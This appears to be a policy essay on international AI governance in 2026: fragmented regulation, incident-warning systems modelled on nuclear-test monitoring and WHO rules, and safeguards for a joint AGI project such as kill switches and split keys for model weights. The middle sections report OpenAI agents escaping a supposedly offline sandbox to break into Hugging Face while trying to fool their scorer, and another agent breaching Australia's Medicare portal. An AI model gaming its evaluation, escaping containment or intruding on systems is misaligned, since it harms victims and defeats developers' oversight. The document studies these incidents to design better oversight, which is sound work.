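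Forum shopping is a related problem, in which a government or company takes an issue to whichever institution will treat it most favorably. Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp wrote in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) that a central body would make forum shopping harder, have more political influence, and help poor countries, which can't afford to send experts to a dozen separate negotiations. But it could take years to create and be slow to change afterward, and it might have to adopt weak rules to persuade every country to join. They thought a badly designed central body could be worse than a fragmented system. In a companion paper, *Fragmentation and the Future*, they expected the fragmentation to continue for the time being and recommended watching whether the institutions learned to work together.

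Six years later, *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that they have not. Different laws treat AI as a product, a platform or a piece of infrastructure, and there is no shared account of who is responsible for what. Regulators also pay most attention to AI that is already in use, after developers have made the important design choices. Instead of a single regulator, the paper proposes a federal, polycentric system in which people, states, companies and advanced AI systems check one another. It limits its argument to liberal democracies with market economies, which is a serious gap for a worldwide defense.

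Blurred responsibility can be a bigger danger than having too few regulators. If three regulators each have an independent 50% chance of noticing a dangerous model, all three miss it 12.5% of the time. If each relaxes because the others are also watching, and its chance falls to 20%, all three miss it 51% of the time, which is slightly worse than having a single regulator with a 50% chance. Giving one regulator the main responsibility for each model, while letting the others step in if that regulator does nothing, would therefore help.

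### The patchwork of late 2026

The rules that now apply to the leading AI companies are polycentric, although nobody designed them that way. The EU has the strongest powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test models, order a company to withdraw a model from the EU market, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies must also report serious incidents involving the most powerful models.

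In the United States, some of the new rules come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the state. Legislators dropped a requirement for outside audits before passing the bill.

The federal government has mostly relied on voluntary promises. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a presidential order from June that set up voluntary government checks of frontier models before their release. Six companies promised in the White House accord of September 29 to have internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord, which President Trump called "morally binding", has no formal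 enforcement mechanism and doesn't appear to cover the rest of the industry.

The companies have since agreed on dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic met with administration officials on December 3 and agreed to form their internal teams and hire their outside auditors by December 31. They also promised minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to have their board committees meet by then. The auditors may therefore start work a month before they have minimum standards to check against.

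Each company will also choose its own auditor, which conflicts with Elinor Ostrom's principle that monitors should answer to everyone who depends on the rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells AI audits, so it could gain from stricter standards, but her question is a good one, because an auditor that can lose a client by writing a harsh report has a reason to write a mild one.

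Outsiders can learn a lot when a company gives them enough access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, for example, studied how OpenAI's agents reasoned and worked together during the Hugging Face hack, but only after the attack. An evaluator inside a laboratory would need to see models during training and be free to warn a government without the company's permission.

The administration also created a "Super Intelligence Force" in October, using Trump's preferred name for AI. It is a group of officials that coordinates federal policy under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the group will review how the government learns about AI breaches and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing law. Its report is due after 120 days, around the start of February 2027.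 The group is also considering how existing liability laws might apply to AI companies, according to Baker Botts.

The Force's second goal, keeping the United States ahead in AI, may conflict with safety. In Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), Clayton argues that the two goals go together, because falling behind would increase the risks from America's adversaries. He may be right about those risks, but an official who must keep the country in the lead will find it hard to recommend that its companies slow down, and other countries will be less willing to share information with him.

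### What nobody covers

The overlapping authorities cover some of the five tasks much better than others. Several work on detection, but a company may have to report the same incident separately to the EU and California, and little connects the major powers apart from a planned US–China channel for AI incidents. Enforcement is strongest in the EU and weaker in California, and the accord is voluntary.

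None of these arrangements provides for defensive AI that every country could use. The companies build some for themselves and their customers, but they decide who gets it and on what terms. The arrangements also don't establish who would decide how to respond to a rogue AI running in several countries, or who would make sure that everyone carried out the response.

The rules also work mostly through orders to developers. If the European Commission tells a company to withdraw a dangerous model, the company can switch it off on its own servers. But if the model has already copied itself onto rented computers in Ireland, Brazil and Singapore, the company may not know where the copies are and would have no authority over the data centers. Each government would have to find the copies on its territory and decide what to do, and nobody has the job of checking that all three succeeded.

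## Can states share warnings but keep their own response?

Ireland, Brazil and Singapore could act only against copies of a rogue AI that they knew about, and they could learn of those copies through a shared warning system. Sensors in many countries would send data to one center, which would pass everything on to every member, and each member would decide for itself what to do. States that join would give up much less than states that lend troops to an allied commander, because they would share only information.

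### The nuclear test-ban network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions. It has never entered into force, because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not. The countries that signed it built its monitoring network anyway, and a commission in Vienna runs it. About nine tenths of the planned 321 stations and 16 laboratories, spread across 89 countries, are finished.

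To detect an explosion, 170 stations record waves in the ground, 11 record sound in the oceans, and 60 record sound in the air that is too low for people to hear. The other 80 sample the air for radioactive particles, and half of these are also meant to detect radioactive gas.

Suppose a country explodes a bomb under a mountain. Within minutes, the ground waves reach stations in several other countries. The stations digitally sign their recordings, so that nobody can alter them unnoticed, and send them to the data center in Vienna. Computers there compare the arrival times. If the waves travel 8 kilometers a second and reach one station 50 seconds before another, the source is 400 kilometers closer to the first. Many such comparisons together give the location.

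Members receive an automatic list of events within about two hours, and analysts correct it over the following days. Experts can usually tell an explosion from an earthquake by its waves, because an explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, while in an earthquake two masses of rock slide past each other. But only radioactive material can prove that an explosion was nuclear, and radioactive gas may take weeks to seep out of the ground.

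Every member has equal access to the raw data and the analysis, so a small country doesn't have to believe what a great power's intelligence agency tells it. The center can filter out events that look natural, but the treaty leaves the final judgment to the members, so nobody gains much by pressuring the center.

The network has detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. More than 20 stations recorded the first one, in 2006, although it was small and much of the network had not been built yet. Two weeks later, a station in northern Canada picked up radioactive xenon from it. Pooled data can also prevent a false accusation. In August 1997, American officials suspected Russia of a nuclear test on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya. Seismologists who compared recordings from several countries placed the event under the sea, more than 100 kilometers from the test site, and concluded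 that it was an earthquake.

Members can still switch off their own sensors. After a deadly explosion at a Russian missile range in August 2019, several Russian radioactivity stations stopped sending data. Very small tests may also go unnoticed. In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret test in June 2020, and the commission replied that its stations had detected nothing consistent with one. The network reliably detects explosions equal to about 500 tons of TNT, so it could have missed a smaller test. The dispute may never end, because there is no judge to settle it.

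Detection also didn't stop North Korea, which conducted five more nuclear tests after other countries detected its first in 2006. They responded with sanctions, which made its nuclear program more expensive but did not end it.

### The health regulations

The World Health Organization (WHO) has more authority over warnings. Its International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, give a government 48 hours to assess a suspicious outbreak and another 24 hours to report it if it might become an international emergency. The government must report the outbreak if at least two of these conditions are met: it is serious, it is unusual, it could spread abroad, or other countries might restrict travel or trade because of it. A few diseases, such as smallpox, always require a report.

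The WHO can also pick up unofficial reports, such as news stories, and ask the government to respond within 24 hours. After hearing from a committee of experts, its director-general can declare an emergency even if the affected country objects. The declaration comes with recommendations that no country has to follow.

Amendments in force since September 2025 also let the director-general declare a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alarm for a disease that threatens to spread widely and overwhelm health systems. Each country must also name an authority to carry out the regulations. The WHO still can't close a border or order a lockdown, but the United States rejected the amendments, saying they threatened its sovereignty. Even a center that can only advise may therefore lose a major member.

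Governments have often reported outbreaks late. SARS appeared in southern China in November 2002, but China did not report it to the WHO until February 2003. Countries rewrote the International Health Regulations partly in response, but the WHO still first learned of Covid-19 from a notice on the Wuhan health authority's website, on December 31, 2019. It asked China for details the next day and received an answer on January 3. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus's genome by then, but the sequence did not become public until January 11.

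Fear of the consequences is one reason for such delays. When South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, other countries banned flights from southern Africa within days, and the South African government complained that the world was punishing it for its skill in finding new variants. If a country reported a rogue AI, others might similarly cut its data centers off from their networks.

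A central body can be slow too. The WHO declared an emergency over Ebola in West Africa in August 2014, about five months after Guinea reported the outbreak. By then, more than 900 people had died. It declared one over Covid-19 on January 30, 2020, a week after its expert committee first met and failed to agree on whether to call it an emergency.

Many governments then did little until March, and an independent panel that reviewed the response called February 2020 a lost month. This is the strongest evidence against leaving the response to each state, because the warning was already public. But separate decisions also let some governments act early. Taiwan, which is not a WHO member, began checking passengers from Wuhan on December 31, a month before the declaration. If every country had needed the center's permission to act, Taiwan would have started those checks a month later.

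### Any two out of five

An AI warning system would need a threshold for how much evidence justifies an alert. Suppose five centers in different countries examine the same suspicious events. Each catches 80% of real threats and raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless events, and their errors are independent. The system issues an alert if at least two centers flag the same event.

The chance that all five miss a real threat is 0.2^5, or about 0.03%, and the chance that exactly one catches it is 5 × 0.8 × 0.2^4, or 0.64%, so at least two catch it 99.3% of the time. For a harmless event, the chance that no center raises an alarm is about 77.4%, and the chance that exactly one does is about 20.4%, so the network raises a false alarm 2.3% of the time. The network catches more real threats than a single center and raises fewer false alarms. The table shows how these rates change if the network requires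 more or less agreement.

| Centers that must agree | Real threats caught | Harmless events that cause an alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 22.6% |
| 2 | 99.3% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 94.2% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 73.7% | 0.003% |
| 5 | 32.8% | 0.00003% |

Even with the two-center rule, most alerts could be false, because real threats are rare. If the centers examine 1,000 events a year and five are real threats, the network will catch all five in most years, but it will also raise about 22 false alarms, so only about 18% of alerts will be real.

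Some countries should act on such an alert and others shouldn't. Suppose an attack would cost a country $1 billion and a shutdown would prevent it. An 18% chance of attack is then an expected loss of $180 million. A country that can shut down its data centers for $100 million should do so, but one that would lose $300 million because its hospitals run on the same kind of data center should wait for more evidence. A central verdict would impose one threshold on both countries. With the raw data, each can set its own, although the AI may keep running in the country that waits and attack the other from there.

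The figures depend heavily on the centers making errors independently. Suppose all five centers use the same detection software, and a tenth of real threats can evade it completely. Each center still catches 80% of threats overall, but because of this common-cause failure the network catches only about 90%, missing 15 times as many as before.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The calculation assumes that the centers receive the evidence. In July 2026, two companies each held part of the evidence about the same attack, and for several days neither knew it.

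OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents with some safeguards switched off, on computers that were supposed to have no internet access. Many agents had tasks that were probably impossible, and they began looking for ways to cheat. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They shared discoveries and divided up the work, but sometimes obstructed each other. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

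The table draws mostly on the technical report that OpenAI published in August, with details from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew what |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchange messages and reach the internet during training | An internal OpenAI team sees some of this |
| June 27 | A security tool at OpenAI raises an alert | Responders trace the activity to a test and advise that it need not stop |
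| July 5 | OpenAI investigates the crash of a shared software service | Responders find that someone has taken it over, and repair it; their leaders don't grasp the importance of the messages |
| July 7–8 | OpenAI resumes the tests, and agents get back onto the internet | OpenAI doesn't notice |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects an intruder that week |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack | The public learns that AI agents carried it out, but not whose |
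| July 17 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data | OpenAI sees itself as a possible victim |
| July 19 | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own systems | OpenAI sees no connection with Hugging Face |
| July 20 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about stolen passwords and keys | The companies find that they are probably investigating the same attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces its role | The public learns whose agents they were |
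| August 26 | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports | The public learns how the agents worked together |

OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection almost by accident. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at a security conference, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them. Hugging Face had also come across the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

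A shared center could have looked for such matches automatically. If both companies had sent it the suspicious addresses and accounts they found, it might have connected the two cases several days sooner. But the break-in was over by July 13, so a faster match after Hugging Face's announcement would not have prevented it.

An international center can't pool warnings that stay inside one team at one company. To prevent the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI would have had to take its earlier alerts more seriously. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one team had seen some of the agents' messages in May, but the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know how important the messages were. OpenAI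 is now centralizing its incident response and writing rules for when staff must pass a warning upward.

Most of this timeline comes from OpenAI's own account. Wijk and his two colleagues spent six days at the company and took no payment, but their work did not cover OpenAI's response or the earlier incidents in training. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they wrote that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, which cites unnamed people familiar with the investigation, also reports that OpenAI noticed the attack only after Hugging Face had contained it.

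The attack also shows why members of a warning system need their own means of response. Hugging Face first tried to use commercial AI models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they did not distinguish investigators from criminals. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with openly available weights, on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours, when it would normally have taken days. A country that depended on a foreign company's AI might get an alert in time and still be unable to investigate it.

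Members would also have to approve some measures in advance, such as cancelling stolen credentials, because attacks can spread quickly. Willison writes that the agents took control of several groups of computers less than 13 hours after first getting into Hugging Face's servers.

### Eighty-four days

A similar failure of communication kept Australia's government from learning about a break-in for three months. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. The agent read non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records.

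Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* dates the break-in to June 18 (June 19 in Australia). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, based on documents released to the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI had recorded the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On September 10, it emailed the agency that runs Medicare. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI explained the gap by saying it had been "validating and investigating the facts".

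The email went to a public inbox for security tips, which staff checked once a day, and nobody read it until the following afternoon. The agency informed the Australian Cyber Security Centre on September 15. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the email arrived. The public found out on September 23, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese spoke to reporters in New York.

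About 55 of the 84 days between the break-in and the email passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, and the other 29 passed afterward. A rule requiring companies to report breaches within five days of discovery would have moved the email up to about August 17, still 60 days after the break-in. Faster discovery would have helped more, and Australia's own sensors should have caught the agent. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would also examine why its systems missed it.

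### Reports and sensors

The test-ban network works because an explosion shakes the ground in other countries, whether or not the country responsible admits to it. A rogue AI running quietly in a data center may leave no trace abroad. The evidence is in the logs of the companies that built or host it, so a warning system would have to rely mostly on reports, as the WHO does. Once the AI attacks somebody, the victim can detect the attack from its own logs, as Hugging Face did. Medicare did not, so victims would need much better detection before a warning system could rely on them.

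Independent sensors would also encourage honest reports. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a company $50 million in lost business, and a hidden incident has a 20% chance of being discovered. The company does better by keeping quiet unless exposure would cost it more than $250 million. If victims and cloud companies could detect 80% of incidents on their own, reporting would be cheaper whenever exposure would cost more than $62.5 million.

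Equal access to all data would be riskier for AI than for nuclear tests, because members could use a report of an unrepaired security flaw to break into systems, whereas they couldn't use an earthquake recording as a weapon. OpenAI told a software maker about one of the flaws its agents had used on July 6, before any public announcement. A shared center could similarly send the attacker's addresses and accounts to all members immediately, but withhold the technical details until the software's maker had repaired the flaw. Independent inspectors should check that the center doesn't misuse the information it withholds.

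### Who must report what

California's SB 53 requires large developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But an attack like the one on Hugging Face might not qualify as a critical safety incident, because loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and deception by a model counts only under certain conditions.

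In the EU, a code of practice gives developers of the most powerful models two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Both deadlines start when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. They are shorter than California's 15 days, but a report filed at either deadline would come too late to stop an attack that unfolds in 13 hours. A report to California or the EU also doesn't automatically reach the country where the victim is.

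An international network of AI safety institutes could pass such reports on. Nine countries and the EU launched it in November 2024, and its members have tested models together and compared their methods. The members renamed it in 2025 to emphasize measurement and evaluation. The network could provide technical staff for a warning center, but it doesn't require members to warn each other about incidents, and China doesn't belong to it. Australia is a member, and the Medicare case suggests that the country should first make sure its own institute hears about incidents at home.

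### The channel between the United States and China

The most important gap is between the two countries with the strongest AI. On September 25, 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). China confirmed both the next day, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The two governments planned the next round for November.

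It is unclear whether that round took place. On November 11, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the US and China would share testing methods and create the direct alert channel at a dialogue in the Chinese city of Shenzhen. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month and talked about AI. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent afterward announced a separate understanding, that no major military operation should begin without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding. A conversation between the leaders also doesn't replace a working session between the officials who would run the channel.

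Practical details are missing too. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on November 17 that public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy analyst Paul Triolo says both governments would first need domestic systems that require companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on when to notify each other. The United States has no such federal system, so an American official might learn of an incident no sooner than the public.

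Triolo thinks one likely trigger for a warning is an AI agent that gains unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face and Medicare had attacked Chinese systems, a warning would have been required under Triolo's threshold but probably not under Chan's. A low threshold would produce more false alarms, but it would also give officials on both sides practice with the channel before a crisis.

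Each government may also hesitate to reveal how much it can detect, or to admit that one of its companies has lost control of a powerful model. Triolo says the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. The two countries could start by sharing only which systems are affected and whether the attack is continuing, without describing the model. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, even this limited information could help Beijing recognize that the break-in was an accident before deciding how to respond.

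## How could a joint AI project be kept from any one member's control?

In a joint AI project, several governments would fund and oversee the development of frontier AI together, whereas countries that only share warnings still develop AI separately. If the project got far ahead of everyone else, a member that took control of it could dominate the other members and the rest of the world.

The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed a detailed design that might keep a joint AI project out of any one member's control. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes his plan and a plain-English draft of the treaty. He calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the organization that built the first global network of communications satellites. He tentatively thinks it is the best feasible option, but he worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power,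 and he is sure that many of the details are wrong.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes a plan that gives other countries real influence over only a few decisions and leaves the rest to the United States. This should make the project easier for the United States to accept and less likely to get stuck in committees. But it protects the other members only if those few decisions are the ones that matter and the United States respects the outcome when it loses.

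### The original Intelsat

The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded Intelsat in 1964. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States was far enough ahead to build the satellite network alone. It chose to work with partners mainly because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and because other countries would have to build ground stations or let Americans build them. The founders agreed in two years, partly by keeping the group small and leaving the permanent rules for later.

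A member's votes depended on how much it would use the network, which the founders first estimated from telephone traffic. The United States counted long-distance calls to places like Hawaii and Guam, and received 60.1% of the votes. Its share could never fall below 50.5%, no matter how many countries joined. But for fourteen kinds of important decision, it needed support from members with another 12.5% of the votes, so it had to win over at least some Europeans. If a dispute about the budget, contracts or launches lasted more than 60 days, it needed only another 8.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them.

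The permanent rules took effect in 1973 and gave the United States much less power. Under the agreement (United Nations, 1981), no member of the board of governors could cast more than 40% of the votes. An important decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, however few votes they had. An American governor with 40% of the votes could block the first kind of majority without allies, but needed three to block the second. On a board of 20, for example, 17 governors could overrule the United States and two allies.

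By 1996 the American share of the investment in Intelsat had fallen to 19%, according to *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. It was still the largest share among the 139 member countries. The members privatized Intelsat in 2001, after it had lost much of its business to private satellites and fiber-optic cables.

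So a dominant member can agree in advance to lose its dominance, and then lose it. But Forethought points out that everyone in 1964 expected the American lead to shrink, and that the United States mostly cared about early choices such as the type of satellite. A country that expected AGI to widen its lead would have less reason to accept the same bargain. AGI might also let a country overpower its partners, which a telephone satellite could not do.

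### Nine founders

MacAskill proposes that the founding members be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the semiconductor industry. He leaves out Taiwan in the hope that China will join later as an ordinary member. He admits that this group is unrepresentative and unfair to most of the world's population.

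The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, meaning those that don't attack members or train very large models without the project's permission. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries and to companies, but companies would get no votes.

Members would also need permission to train any model with more than 10²⁷ calculations. This would give the project a monopoly on the most capable AI, though the advantages of a monopoly over several competing projects are uncertain. MacAskill wants the monopoly so that the project can slow down at dangerous moments. He thinks most of the benefit comes from combining the monopoly with limits that stop the leading country from becoming a dictatorship.

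A simple majority would settle ordinary questions. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. These decisions include choosing the company that builds the AI, deciding when to deploy a model or release its weights, and setting limits on the rules that the AI follows.

### Counting the votes

If all equity counts, the United States wins every ordinary vote alone with its 52%. It can also block any major decision, because everyone else holds only 48%. To pass a major decision, it needs another 14.7 percentage points. The other eight founders hold 15, which is barely enough, so if even one of them refused, the United States would almost certainly need votes from countries outside the founding group.

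But the draft treaty leaves open whether shares without votes count toward the total. If they don't, and no other country buys any of the 23%, only 77% of the equity counts. The United States then has 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, which is just over two thirds. Only the rule that six founders must agree would stop it from making major decisions alone.

That rule appears in MacAskill's summary of the plan but not in his draft treaty, which requires only two thirds of the votes. Under the draft, the United States might therefore be able to deploy a model, change whom the AI obeys, or amend the treaty without anyone else's consent. MacAskill probably didn't intend this, and adding two sentences to the treaty would prevent it.

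The American share could be even higher. The draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, so countries in good standing that haven't joined may not be able to vote with their 10%.

| Equity that counts | Total | US share of votes | Can the US reach two thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100 | 52.0% | No |
| Founders' shares and the 10% for countries in good standing | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
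| Founders' shares only | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |

Other countries could bring the United States back below two thirds by buying shares. They would need a little over 1% of all equity in the second case and a little over 11% in the third. Refusing a country that wanted to join would be a major decision, but the timing of share sales isn't on the draft's list of such decisions. So the United States might be able to delay the sales by an ordinary vote, or sell the shares to companies instead.

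Restoring the count of founders would help a good deal, because the United States would then need five allies and any four founders could block it. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could together do this, though all four depend on the United States for their defense and might find it hard to refuse. The treaty could also copy Intelsat's later rule and cap every member at 40% of the vote, but MacAskill thinks the United States would insist on a majority.

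Ordinary decisions may matter as much as major ones. The draft's list of major decisions doesn't mention choosing the project's director, hiring its guards or deciding how many copies of a model work inside the project. The list does include deploying a model, but it is unclear whether that covers internal use. If the United States appointed a director by an ordinary vote, he could have thousands of copies working for him before the project officially deployed anything.

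MacAskill's rules are also temporary, as Intelsat's first ones were. The deadline for agreeing on permanent rules would be five years after the project develops AGI or 2045, whichever comes first. An expert committee would decide, if necessary, when the project had reached AGI. Since appointing the committee isn't on the list of major decisions either, the United States could choose experts who were slow to recognize AGI. The draft has no provision for what would happen if the members missed the deadline.

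### Who can switch it off?

Voting rules don't help if a member ignores them. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, gives the example of Britain, which helped the United States build the atomic bomb. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed that full cooperation would continue after the war unless both countries decided to end it. In 1946 Congress passed a law that ended this cooperation, and the British had to develop the technology again at great expense.

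MacAskill therefore adds physical safeguards. Half of the project's computers would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, so an American government that seized every data center on its soil would get only half the computers. The leaders of every founding country would also have access to kill switches for the data centers. Of these safeguards, the draft treaty includes only the division of the computers.

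Giving every founder a shutdown switch would make a takeover harder, but each founder could also use its switch for blackmail. Suppose the project earns $500 million a day. A founder that could shut it down for a month could threaten a loss of $15 billion and demand $3 billion not to do so. The other members might pay, and then face the same demand from another founder. A hostile country could also bully the weakest founder into using its switch, or steal the codes.

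Bostrom suggests a way for several countries to share the power to stop a project. Each would hold a secret key and use it to sign messages sent at regular intervals, and the data centers would run only while enough messages kept arriving. No country could stop the project alone, but a large enough group could do so by withholding its messages.

Suppose the eight founders other than the United States hold keys. Each has a 2% chance per year of withholding its messages for a bad reason, and an 80% chance of recognizing a real American takeover and withholding them in response. If any one founder can stop the project, the chance of an unjustified shutdown is about 15% per year. If six must act together, that chance is almost zero, but they would stop a takeover only 80% of the time. Requiring three works much better on these assumptions, with a 0.04% chance per year of an unjustified shutdown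 and a 99.9% chance of stopping a takeover.

However, the founders might not decide independently. The United States could threaten all eight with the same tariffs, or promise each a share of the gains. Three of eight would still be a better rule than one or six, but the real chance of stopping a takeover would be lower than 99.9%.

The messages would also have to expire quickly. If each one allowed a data center to run for a week, the new owner would have up to a week to use the AI after the founders stopped cooperating. During that time, engineers with physical access to the machines might find a way around the switch. The switches would need chips that stop working when somebody tampers with them, and the founders would have to test those chips in advance.

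MacAskill suspects that the United States would refuse to give other countries such switches. He mentions a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. If founders owned chips in proportion to their equity, the eight founders other than the United States could destroy only about 22% of the chips. The United States would find this version easier to accept because the other founders would have much less power to stop a takeover.

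### Nine pieces of one key

A country that lost half its computers could still run the project's AI if it had the weights. MacAskill wants to encrypt the weights, if technically feasible, so that nobody can unlock them unless six founders agree. He suggests a method called Shamir's Secret Sharing.

The method works because two points determine a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7, and we want to split it among three people so that any two can recover it. We choose a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7 and rises by 3 at each step. The first, second and third person receive the line's height after one, two and three steps, which is 10, 13 and 16. Any two of them can draw the line and follow it back to 7. One person alone learns nothing about the secret, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere.

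We can require six people instead of two by replacing the line with a curve that takes six points to determine. Each founder receives one point, and the secret is the key that unlocks the weights. A thief with five points still knows nothing about the key. Real systems use very large whole numbers and keep only the remainders after dividing by a prime number, so the thief can't infer anything from the size of the numbers either.

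The founders would then have equal power over the stored weights, regardless of their equity. The United States would need five other founders to unlock the model, and any six of the others could unlock it without the United States. If a fire or a spy destroyed three pieces, the remaining six would be enough to unlock it. But any four founders could keep the model locked, even if they held less than 8% of the equity, so they could demand concessions whenever the project needed the model.

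The method protects weights only while they are in storage. To run a model, the chips must work with the unlocked weights, and during training the weights change constantly. Whoever controls the building may be able to copy the unlocked weights and then use the copy without any of the nine pieces. Copying two terabytes of weights over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 27 minutes.

Split keys and switches would work best together. If the switches also erased the chips' memory, a government that seized a data center would have only locked files, which it couldn't open without five other founders. This protection would fail if the government had already copied the weights. A government planning a takeover would probably copy them first, so inspectors from other countries should monitor the data center's outgoing connections and anyone who can attach a storage device.

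The chip supply offers another, weaker safeguard. The machines that make the most advanced chips come from the Netherlands, so the other founders could refuse to supply a member that broke the rules. The threat would be serious while the project was still growing, but it would do little once the United States had enough chips to run AGI, which is also when a takeover would be most tempting.

### Controls inside the project

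The project's own director or staff might also try to take control. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes controls for a project run by the US government alone. It mostly sets aside concentration of power, but several of its ideas would help a joint project guard against it.

The most important safeguard would be a civilian board of technical experts with binding powers. It would decide whether the project could train a larger model or use a new one internally, but it would have no say over how governments used the AI for strategic purposes. A partial model is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an American agency with up to five members, at most three of whom may come from the same political party. A joint project could similarly limit each country to, for instance, two of nine seats.

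A board that can only refuse permission is relatively safe, because a country that gained control of it could delay the project but couldn't direct the AI against anyone. Major decisions should still require the founders' vote as well as the board's permission, since a board under one country's control might approve whatever that country wanted.

Project staff would have to stop at several points and argue, with evidence, that it was safe to continue. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests doing this before the first stage of training, after it, before internal use, and whenever the model gets access to more data, systems or computing power. At least two thirds of the board, or a similarly large majority, would have to agree each time. The check before internal use would stop a director from using a model before the members had voted on it, which MacAskill's plan might allow.

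She would also let any member of the technical staff stop a training run immediately, much as any worker on a Toyota assembly line can stop production. Staff would go through a contact person who has no dealings with the model, so that the model can't talk that person out of stopping the run. The employee might have to justify the pause within an hour, and increasingly senior people would have to approve longer pauses. If each of 1,000 employees stopped training for one hour a year, the project would lose about 11% of its training time. That would be expensive, but most employees would probably never stop a run.

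A similar rule could make the founders' switches less useful for blackmail. Each founder could stop the project alone for 24 hours once a year, and a longer stop would require three founders to agree. In the earlier example, the largest loss one founder could threaten would fall from $15 billion to $500 million. If the founder had seen a real problem, the other governments would still have a day to investigate it.

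She wants the data centers to have no connection to outside networks, which would make the weights harder to steal but would also rule out remote shutdown switches. For an American project, she solves this by having the president send the shutdown order to a designated person inside the data center. In a joint project, each founder could station an officer at every data center who had to enter a code each day to keep it running. This would be slower than a remote switch. The host country could arrest the officers, but that wouldn't get the codes entered.

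### Who watches the staff?

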